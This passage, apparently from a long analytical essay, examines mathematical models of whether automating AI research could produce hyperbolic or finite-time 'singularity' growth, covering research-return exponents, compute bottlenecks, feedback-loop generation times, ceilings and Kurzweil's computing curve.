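The paper also describes how loosely such data constrain the blow-up date and the exponent p. With population figures up to 2000, Johansen and Sornette could assume a blow-up in 2030, 2040 or 2050 and get a reasonable fit each time, with p falling from about 2.1 to 1.9.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* uses equations with terms in N and N² but does not try N log N. This omission matters more because the paper treats eras separately, and the logarithmic law fits 1500 to 1900 well if the same constants don't also have to fit the ancient world.

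For the years after 2000, Yakovenko modifies the hyperbola with a formula borrowed from quantum physics, so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. World population had already reached 8.06 billion in 2023, and if it kept growing by about 1% a year, roughly the 2020 rate, it would exceed Yakovenko's maximum by the end of 2025. The formula makes population fall after 2030 as steeply as it rose before, but no data yet exist for those years.

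## How research returns decide the exponent

Kremer's model assumes that a given number of people improve technology by the same percentage each year, however advanced it already is. If ideas become harder to find, that percentage falls. AI systems that do research might then fail to restart hyperbolic growth, even if their number rose as fast as technology. The outcome depends on two exponents in an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Many recent models of AI improving AI start from that equation.

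### Jones's equation

Jones's growth law for technology, A, is

A' = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how well research divides among people working at the same time. With λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the speed of progress, because some duplicate one another's work and all of them spend time on coordination. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β is the strength of fishing-out, whose effect is easiest to see in the growth rate:

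A'/A = δ L^λ / A^β

A fixed number of researchers therefore produces slower and slower growth. If technology starts at 1 and initially grows by 10% a year, with β = 0.5, its level after t years is (1 + 0.05t)². It reaches 4 after twenty years, when it is growing by 5% a year, and 9 after forty, when it is growing by 3.3%. Steady growth of 10% would have brought it to about 55 after forty years.

Technology can still grow exponentially if the number of researchers does. Its growth rate stays constant when the gain from L^λ offsets the loss from A^β, which happens when technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, r. Economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. If chips improve by 10% a year while the effort behind them grows by 5%, r is 2. Equivalently, as Forethought's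 *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* explains, r is the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles.

### From λ and β to p

Now let AI systems do all the research. Ord follows recent economic models in taking A as the computational efficiency of AI software and writing the amount of AI labour as

L = C × A

where C is the computing power available for research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Jones's equation becomes

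A' = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, this is a power law with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Software efficiency reaches infinity in finite time if λ > β, that is, if r > 1.

The letter r is easy to misread because Ord uses it for p, while other papers use it for λ/β. Both numbers are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, but they usually differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, p is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5.

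The value of r alone also doesn't determine when the blow-up happens. Halving both exponents, to 0.3 and 0.2, leaves r at 1.5 but lowers p to 1.1. If software initially improves at a rate of 100% a year, the blow-up is five years away with the original exponents and ten years away with the halved ones.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives examples that ignore stepping on toes, so λ is 1 and p is 2 − 1/r. (Moravec's case V = W^a gave the same formula, with a in place of r.) Eth and Davidson assume that software takes a month to double when AI first takes over the research. With r = 3, each later doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so infinitely many would take less than three months. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so growth keeps slowing, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first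 year. They very roughly compare that with the current yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined. Over the first year, the starting speed can matter as much as whether r is above 1.

### Ideas have become harder to find

The best-known measurements of fishing-out come from Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get the number of researchers it could have hired. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by that number. Under Kremer's assumption, research productivity would be constant.

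Research productivity in computer chips fell steeply. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

These declines imply very different values of β. Research productivity for chips fell by about 7% a year while transistor density grew by about 35% a year, so with λ = 1, β is 7/35, or 0.2, and r is about 5. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while technology grew by less than 2%, so β is about 3 and r is about one-third. Eth and Davidson cite similar values of r for computing hardware, about 7 historically and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they think both may be somewhat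 too high because factories also learned from experience.

Growth can therefore blow up even when ideas are getting harder to find. Research effort on chips rose eighteenfold, while chips improved by a factor of millions over the same period. If the designers had been software whose numbers rose with chip performance, their labour would have grown far more than eighteenfold. In the wider economy, ideas get harder to find quickly enough to stop such a loop, unless higher output also pays for more researchers.

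### Estimates for AI software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The table gives their central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them. The last column shows what each would mean if AI took over the research, with λ = 1 and fixed hardware.

| Software | r | Each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 19% longer |
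| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant row because it uses deep learning, the method behind current AI. Its 90% range, 0.8 to 2.4, includes both outcomes. The range also doesn't account for error in the measure of effort, the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. The estimate concerns the computing needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. Eth and Davidson reply that the two kinds of efficiency improved at nearly the same pace in image recognition, doubling about every 16 months for training and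 15 for running.

They estimate that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. They start from figures like those in the table, then raise them to account for improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning, and for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Each of these might double r. The range is a judgement based on uncertain evidence, not a statistical interval. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was growing while researchers made this progress. With λ = 1, those limits correspond to growth exponents of 0 and 1.5, or anything from linear growth to a blow-up within months.

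A newer figure falls inside that range. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that the training efficiency of AI software tripled every year. They estimate that research effort, including staff and computing for experiments, also tripled, so r is about 1.

The result is sensitive to the first input, the rate of software progress. One cited estimate puts progress at the largest scale at 2.5-fold a year, which would give r = 0.8, and another puts progress across all AI software at tenfold a year, which would give r = 2.1. The growth of research effort is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If these systems already make up much of its research effort, that effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, and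 r would be lower unless software progress has sped up as well.

### Experiments also need computers

AI researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea. According to a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing for the final training of its products, and the rest went to experiments and other development. If the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold but the hardware stayed the same, they might spend most of their time waiting for computers.

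How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A high σ means that replacement is easy. The table shows how much research a laboratory could do with more labour and the same computing, if the two inputs start out equally important.

| AI labour | Research with σ = 0.5 | Research with σ = 1 | Research with σ = 2 |
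|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

When σ is below 1, fixed computing caps research effort, however many researchers there are. Jones's equation then behaves as it does with a fixed number of researchers, and growth slows. When σ is above 1, research eventually rises in proportion to labour, and growth again blows up if r exceeds 1. In the middle column, where σ is 1, research rises as the square root of labour, so r has to exceed 2 for a blow-up. If labour counted for a third of research effort, r would have to exceed 3.

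Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on the staff and computing of leading AI companies. Labour could readily replace computing in one version of their model, but not in another that allowed for experiments having to grow with the size of the best models. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive, but had no better estimate in 2026. They suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

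Eth and Davidson give several reasons to think that fixed hardware would not stop progress, mainly that more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs. If each doubling of A halved the computing needed for a useful experiment, the number of experiments the same computers could run would grow as fast as the number of AI researchers they could run. Neither input would then hold back the other, and the condition would again be r above 1 whatever the value of σ. Laboratories can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing. And a large AI workforce could check designs for mistakes before running them, stop uninformative runs early, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing, such as better prompts.

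The argument that experiments will need less compute fails if researchers can learn only from models close to the largest in use. In that case, when a laboratory uses its efficiency gains to build larger models, its experiments must get larger too. Historical data may also overstate how much software can improve on fixed hardware, since researchers may have found easy improvements each time computers reached a new scale.

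Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this last possibility with an extreme formula in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, capability equals T², and better algorithms do nothing until T grows. Researchers normally estimate algorithmic progress by dividing capability by training compute, which in this case gives T. They would see rapid "software" progress that came entirely from growth in training compute and would stop if that growth stopped. The formula exaggerates the effect, but Gundlach also found that better algorithms have often helped large models most.

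Human labour can be a bottleneck too. In Benjamin Jones's model (*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, 2025), the gains from AI depend on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. If people still had to do a fifth of the work, in sequence with the rest, making AI infinitely fast at the other four-fifths would speed up research only fivefold. The power law L = C × A applies only when AI can do every necessary task.

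### Several technologies at once

The analysis so far has treated better software as the only source of additional AI labour. Better chips also let companies run more AI researchers, who can work on chips as well as software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of technologies that improve one another, together with an economy in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive when these feedback loops are together strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns.

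A simplified version with two technologies shows why the combination matters. Suppose that AI labour is proportional to software efficiency times hardware performance, and that AI does a given share of the research in each field, with the share acting as an exponent on AI labour. A blow-up then requires

(AI's share in software × r for software) + (AI's share in hardware × r for hardware) > 1

If software has an r of 0.8, automating all software research gives a total of 0.8, so growth slows. But if hardware has an r of 5, automating just 5% of hardware research adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.05. Two loops that would each slow down alone can therefore produce a blow-up together. These numbers are illustrative, but Davidson and colleagues report a similar effect in a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress. In that simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in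 other sectors led to a singularity within six years. They add that this can still happen despite bottlenecks if the automation of further tasks advances fast enough.

The economic loop can be stronger still. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the standard growth models based on research, and finds that they generally give explosive growth once output can buy more labour. Let K be the number of machines, which work both in factories and in research. If each machine's output is proportional to A and people reinvest a fixed share of it, then, apart from constants,

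K'/K = A and A' = K^λ A^(1−β)

As growth accelerates, technology's growth rate settles at λ/(1+β) times the machines' growth rate, which is A. So A'/A ends up proportional to A, and technology becomes infinite in finite time. This happens for every positive λ, however large β is, so even the fishing-out that Bloom and his co-authors measured for the whole economy would not prevent it. This result requires machines to replace people completely and the cost of building them to stay constant. If land, energy or minerals run short, additional machines produce less and the result no longer follows.

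An AI company whose systems improve can earn more, or raise more from investors, and spend the money on chips before there is any such effect on the whole economy. While the company is small compared with the chip market, its purchases needn't raise prices much. Hardware then grows, whereas the software-only models assume it is constant, but building data centres takes far longer than copying a program.

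### A calculation for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid most of these complications by measuring how strong the loop is now. They ask whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that technology's growth rate rises with its level while outside inputs such as human labour and training compute stay the same. This condition is weaker than blow-up, since f' = f log f also meets it.

Their loop has three links. More efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort improves software. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. They assume that better algorithms count in the same way as more compute. With r at about 1, the strength of the loop is therefore

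1 × 6.5 × (proportional gain in research effort per point of the index)

which exceeds 1 if each point raises research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Replacing one with the other would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, whereas meeting the threshold would have taken about an elevenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for acceleration to sustain itself, but that they seem to be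 getting stronger.

This conclusion is less secure than the distance between 9% and 15% suggests. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated gain. But the fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from the staff's impressions and concerns another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which is only 2–4% a point over 16 points. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

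Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the weakest link without surveys. Earlier work on trading training compute against inference compute implies that one point on the index is worth about 15–30% more AI researchers. The gain in total research effort is this figure multiplied by AI's share of research spending, which no company publishes. To reach the threshold, AI would have to account for about half of a laboratory's research budget if the figure is 30%, or about all of it if the figure is 15%.

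Since the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a constant percentage gain in research per point means that research speed is exponential in intelligence. At 9% a point, research effort rises as about the 0.56 power of software efficiency. With training compute and the number of copies held constant, a tenfold improvement in software would therefore give only about 3.6 times as much research, while at r = 1 software would need ten times as much to keep improving at the same rate.

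### If the exponent changes

A fitted value of r describes only the period that produced the data, but a blow-up depends on what happens at all higher levels of technology. Eth and Davidson agree that r cannot stay above 1 forever. A fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs, so r must fall to zero at the limit, but they argue that this limit may be far away. By common estimates, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers were training the largest models with nearly 10²⁶ in early 2025. Software could therefore improve a lot just by matching the efficiency of human learning.

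Cunningham and colleagues expect progress to come in spurts, because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose a training run consists of two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one. At first, a 1% gain in that process makes the whole run about 0.5% more efficient. Once the process is ten times as efficient, a further 1% gain adds only about 0.09%, and even making it free would only double the run's original efficiency. Researchers who measured r early in such a spurt could find it above 1 and wrongly forecast a blow-up.

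There may also be a limit to how much research can usefully be done in parallel. In Jones's equation, λ is constant, so enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements in sequence. Trammell proposes that the number of researchers who can usefully work at once is limited at any given time, but rises with better tools. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes side by side.

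If the limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once rises at least as fast as their number, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly, the blow-up comes later or not at all. With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and an initial growth rate of 100% a year, the standard model gives a blow-up in five years. If only A^0.8 researchers can usefully work at once, p falls from 1.2 to 1.08 and the blow-up takes twelve and a half years. At A^(2/3), growth is only exponential. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with everything the others know, but Trammell points out that a large one-time gain in coordination does not remove the limit. He also notes that AI could speed up research by becoming more intelligent instead of more numerous, which his limit does not cover.

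A logarithm would change each of these conclusions differently.

- In a loop that depends on software alone, a logarithm combined with any fishing-out rules out a blow-up, so estimates of r above 1 would describe only a limited range.
- In the 2026 calculation, a logarithm would mean that each point on the index adds a fixed amount to research effort instead of a percentage. If effort rose from 1 to 4 in sixteen equal steps, the first step would be a gain of 19%, above the 15% threshold, and the last a gain of 5%. The average would still be about 9%, but the loop would be weakening.
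- In the economic loop, replacing K^λ with log K gives A' = A^(1−β) log K. Since log K rises at speed A, it eventually grows as A^((1+β)/2), and technology follows a power law with p = (3 − β)/2. This blows up if β is below 1. At β = 1, technology grows exponentially and the number of machines double exponentially.

The third result is surprising because logarithmic returns to research are not enough to prevent a blow-up when machines can build more machines. With the β of 0.2 measured for chips, p would be 1.4. With the β of about 3 for the whole economy, technology would grow roughly linearly, and both technology and the number of machines would stay finite at every date.

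None of these estimates tests whether a logarithm fits better than a power. Erdil and his co-authors assumed constant returns when they estimated r, as did Eth and Davidson when they extended the results. Cunningham and colleagues do not, but their data give only an average over 16 points of the index. They find that the index rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude, which supports a logarithm for capability, but they have "almost no evidence" on how research effort responds to capability. Under a logarithm that response would shrink, but their impression is that it is growing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Trammell writes that the relevant parameter for the limit on parallel work has "barely been studied".

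## Why the length of the feedback loop matters

In a differential equation such as f' = f log f, each improvement speeds up research the instant it appears. Real improvements arrive in steps. A laboratory has to finish training a model before the model can help build its successor, and engineers can't use a faster chip until a factory has made it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, a term from the study of population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Whether growth reaches infinity in finite time depends on how fast the generation time shrinks.

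### Growth in steps

Suppose that capability A rises only at the end of each loop, by the amount A²:

A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. After the first few steps, the number of digits roughly doubles each time, so the growth is double exponential. If each loop takes one year, capability is only 2 after the first year, whereas under the continuous law f' = f², also starting from 1, it has become infinite by then.

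If every feedback loop takes a year, no rule of this kind can make A infinite in finite time, because only finitely many loops finish by any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds even if each loop adds e^A instead of A², which makes A grow like a tower of exponentials that gains a level with every loop.

The logarithmic law also produces slower growth when it is applied in steps. If A starts at 2 and each loop adds A log A, five loops bring it to about 518, whereas five units of time under f' = f log f bring it to a 45-digit number. In the long run, the stepped version grows roughly as n^n, where n is the number of loops. This is faster than any exponential but slower than a double exponential.

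Real loops overlap, since researchers keep improving algorithms while a model trains. Ord suggests a continuous equation for this case, in which the speed of progress depends on the level of technology a fixed time earlier. Technology still cannot reach infinity in a finite time under this equation. During any period as long as the delay, the speed depends only on levels reached before the period began, which are finite.

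### Ord's theorem

A blow-up becomes possible again if the loops keep getting shorter. Let T(n) be the length of the nth loop. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

- the lengths T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total, and
- capability would grow past every finite level if the loops continued forever.

If the loop lengths have no finite total, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot add up to infinity. If capability never exceeds some finite level, it cannot become infinite. If the lengths have a finite total and capability grows past every finite level, then all the loops finish before one fixed date. Capability passes any given level after some number of loops, so it passes every level before that date.

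Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the nth loop takes 1/n years, the condition fails because the total time grows without limit. The first ten loops take 2.9 years, the first thousand take 7.5 and the first million take 14.4. If the nth loop instead takes 1/2^n years, the first ten take 0.999 years and all of them together take exactly one, so the condition is met.

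These two cases correspond to the two growth laws. If each loop doubles the resources available to AI, the length of the nth loop falls as 1/2^n under f' = f², but only as about 1/n under f' = f log f. With the logarithm, the loops shorten too slowly to produce a blow-up.

Ord concludes that a singularity depends much more on shortening the feedback loop than on increasing the gain from each loop. Adding 1 to capability every time is enough for a blow-up if the loops shorten fast enough. Adding 1/n on the nth loop is also enough, because the sum of those gains has no upper limit. With discrete loops, he regards growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time as the default, whereas in continuous time only a narrow range of laws produces it.

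### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled a loop that shortens in this way in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). In Ord's simplified version, AI systems take over the research that keeps computers improving. Each doubling of computer speed then takes half as long as the one before, as it does for Yudkowsky's chip designers. If the first takes two years, the total is

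2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Solomonoff's own figures gave slower growth. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every four years and that the field employs 10,000 computer scientists. Growth becomes hyperbolic once there are as many human-level AI systems as human computer scientists, and reaches infinity eleven years later.

A quadratic speed-up is also enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time, as in Moravec's equations. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, and the first generation takes two years, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

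Solomonoff's sum is finite only if doublings can keep getting shorter without limit, eventually taking a day, then a second, then a billionth of a second. The next table shows how the two-year example changes if doublings have a minimum length.

| Shortest possible doubling | Improvement after 4 years | Time to improve a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| no minimum | infinite | just under 4 years |
| 1 month | 64-fold | about 5 years |
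| 6 months | 16-fold | 12 years |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 21 years |
| 2 years (no acceleration) | 4-fold | 40 years |

Any minimum length for the feedback loop, however small, rules out a blow-up. But a minimum of one month delays the millionfold improvement by only about a year, while a minimum of one year delays it by seventeen years, so in practice we need to know how low the minimum is.

### How short a loop can get

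AI development contains many feedback loops of very different lengths. Ord puts the longest at decades, for example designing a successor to the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months. Designing a better scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, can take seconds. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also predicts that the software loop will have the shortest delays, because it requires only training new models, and that chip production will have the longest, because it requires building new factories.

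The fastest loops can't simply replace the slower ones. Ord gives the example of an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold. It might find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same, so the gains probably run out soon. A laboratory could then make further gains by training a better model, but that takes months. After enough better models, it might need better chips, and so a new factory. The loops with the most room for improvement are mostly slow, and each seems likely to have some minimum length that more intelligence cannot remove.

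Training is the step with the most definite published numbers. In a research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks how much training would delay an acceleration driven by software alone. Training a leading model took about three months at the time. He calls the note rough and is less confident in its conclusions than in those of his other work.

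His first calculation starts from an estimate that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the figure could be as low as two or above ten. Training also has to take half as long, or it will hold back the whole cycle. The laboratory can halve the training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computing. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five.

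Five doublings correspond to a growth exponent of p = 1.2, and six to p = 1.17. The time to blow-up is proportional to 1/(p − 1), so going from five doublings to six makes it 20% longer, which is also Davidson's figure. In an extreme scenario where one doubling of efficiency would double the pace without retraining, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings and lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5, so the blow-up takes twice as long.

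Davidson's second calculation gives much longer delays. It begins when AI becomes able to do all AI research, after a training run of 100 days. Without retraining, all the computing power from that run goes into finding better algorithms, which take effect at once. With retraining, half goes into algorithms and half into continually training the AI. The table gives the months until software efficiency becomes infinite in Davidson's model, including cases where the first training run took 30 days.

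| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 100 days | Retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Davidson attributes the difference between his two calculations to their starting assumptions. In the first, laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so training is already quick when AI takes over. In the second, training still takes 100 days then, although software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. He concludes that the acceleration is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training becomes much shorter beforehand or improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompting, turn out to be large.

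The second calculation combines the effect of waiting for a model to train with the effect of sharing computing between research and training. Even if training were instantaneous, halving the computing available for research would double every figure in the "no retraining" column, giving 16, 10, 6 and 2.6 months. The figures in the 30-day column are almost the same, so with short training runs nearly all of the delay comes from sharing the computing. The length of training adds much to the delay only in the 100-day column.

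Both calculations also assume that training can become shorter without limit, which depends on splitting it across more and more chips running in parallel. Davidson notes that retraining could slow progress much more if this isn't possible. By Ord's theorem, a minimum training time of even one day would prevent a blow-up in every row, unless improvements that need no retraining could cause one on their own. Davidson's conclusion that retraining will not stop the acceleration therefore holds only until training approaches its minimum length.

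### Ceilings and the phases of an explosion

Capability may also have a ceiling, and Ord lists several possible kinds. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm. Growth might also stall earlier because of some weakness in the system that started it. Different explosions could therefore end at different levels, and none need reach perfect rationality, though some discussions assume they would.

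Ord counts training data among the possible ceilings, because available data contain little about skills that people can't put into words. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of data would only slow progress. Developers now get much of their data from people, by paying experts or copying software that humans wrote. People can't supply data above human level, so AI would have to produce better data than any that people have made. This will probably work, according to the essay, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality. If that is right, making data would add a step to the feedback loop and lengthen it.

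To put a ceiling into a growth law, Ord subtracts a term that starts very small and grows until it cancels the rest. For f' = f² the result is

f' = f² − f⁴/K

which stops growing when f reaches √K. The speed stays within 1% of the original law until f is a tenth of the way to the ceiling. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the hyperbola accurately describes the first five of the six tenfold increases.

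A minimum generation time limits the speed of growth before capability gets near any ceiling. Growth eventually becomes linear if each loop adds a fixed amount to capability, or exponential if each loop multiplies it by a fixed factor. Ord considers the second case quite plausible, and expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases. Technology first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI does more of the work, the loops shorten and the growth rate rises. When the loops cannot shorten further, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, growth slows and technology levels off at the ceiling.

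For example, suppose each loop raises capability by 50%. The first loop takes a year, and each later one is 10% shorter, until loops reach a minimum of one month. They reach that minimum after a little over nine years, when capability has grown about 17,000-fold. From then on, capability grows by 50% a month, or about 130-fold a year. Ignoring the slowdown near the ceiling, capability would reach a ceiling of a million times its starting level about ten years after the start, almost exactly when it would have become infinite if the loops had kept shortening. It would reach a ceiling of a trillion times its starting level after about thirteen years.

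In the second-to-last phase, each tenfold rise in the ceiling adds almost six months, whereas under the hyperbolic law it would add almost no time. So once feedback loops have a minimum length, the ceiling affects how long the explosion lasts as well as where it ends.

Estimates of that height are very uncertain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates many possible explosions using randomly drawn assumptions. To set the limit, Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the answers. In a discussion on LessWrong, Davidson called these estimates especially speculative. He accepted as fair the criticism that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more probable. The results help show how the size of an explosion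 depends on its limits, but informed guesses cannot establish how many orders of magnitude are available.

### Does the distinction matter in a finite world?

Ord admits that his classification relies on what happens as capability or time goes to infinity, and that it could mislead about a finite world. He hopes it will still be useful, just as the theory of idealised computers with unlimited memory is useful to people who work with real ones.

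Two of his examples show how badly it could mislead. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies capability, A, by 2^A. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n. By the theorem, the second blows up and the first doesn't. But starting from 1, the first reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the second takes about a hundred and one years to blow up and has only just passed 500 after a hundred. The first is therefore the bigger concern for anyone worried about sudden change.

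So we can't tell from the theorem alone which processes are dangerous, and the length of the feedback loops relative to the forecast matters more. The next table applies f' = f² in equal time steps, starting from a level of 1. Each step adds the gain that the law gives for the level at the start of that step. The date t* is when the level becomes infinite under the continuous law.

| Loops that fit in before t* | Level at t* | Time to reach a million |
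|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 × t* |
| 10 | about 6 | 1.6 × t* |
| 100 | about 30 | 1.08 × t* |

Generation time weakens the fastest forecasts most, which agrees with Davidson's finding that retraining makes the largest difference to extreme scenarios. If a model forecasts a blow-up in fifty years and each feedback loop takes six months, the discrete steps delay a millionfold improvement by about 8%, far less than the uncertainty in any such forecast. But if it forecasts a blow-up in five months and a training run takes three, the continuous equation is a poor approximation from the start.

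The length of the feedback loop also affects what to measure. Doubling times can be misleading because they combine the length of a loop with the size of its gain. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, with one loop a year, the average doubling time falls from twelve months in the first loop to just over one month in the fifth. A researcher who recorded only doubling times might expect a singularity, although one is impossible when the loop's length is fixed. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

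Such reports would need to include the gain from each loop, because a laboratory that released models twice as often, with half the improvement in each, would halve its generation time without making faster progress. Some loops have no clear generations, and a few years of falling generation times cannot show where the decline will stop. The reports would still give early warning that research was speeding up and show which step was limiting its speed.

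Slower kinds of growth are not necessarily safe. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, the growth curve would keep its shape, but society would get a decade of progress every year. Ord thinks this could be dangerous in itself, because safety research and society's ability to respond might not speed up as much. New models would also differ more from their predecessors, so there would be fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately capable ones.

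## What the computing and AI records can show

Kurzweil's record of twentieth-century computing is long enough to compare growth rates at widely different levels, which is the clearest way to tell growth laws apart. The AI records are much shorter, but more is known about what caused the growth.

### Kurzweil's curve and the years after it

Kurzweil wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. These doubling times correspond to growth rates of about 23%, 35% and 69% a year, which rules out a plain exponential. He fitted a formula to S, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

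log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This is exactly f' = k f log(f/c), with k = 1.2% a year. The threshold c is 10⁻¹¹ calculations per second, or about one calculation every 3,000 years.

A blow-up fits the three doubling times at least as well. Under a power law, the doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*. If we date Kurzweil's figures to 1905, 1955 and 2005, the doubling time falls by one year every fifty years and reaches zero in 2055, which corresponds to p = 1.03. His own formula gives 3.9, 2.1 and 1.1 years for those dates, so the power law matches his rounded figures better. But the record excludes f' = k f², under which the growth rate would have risen by the same factor as the level. Over that century, the level rose by a factor of nearly 10¹⁵, while the growth rate only tripled.

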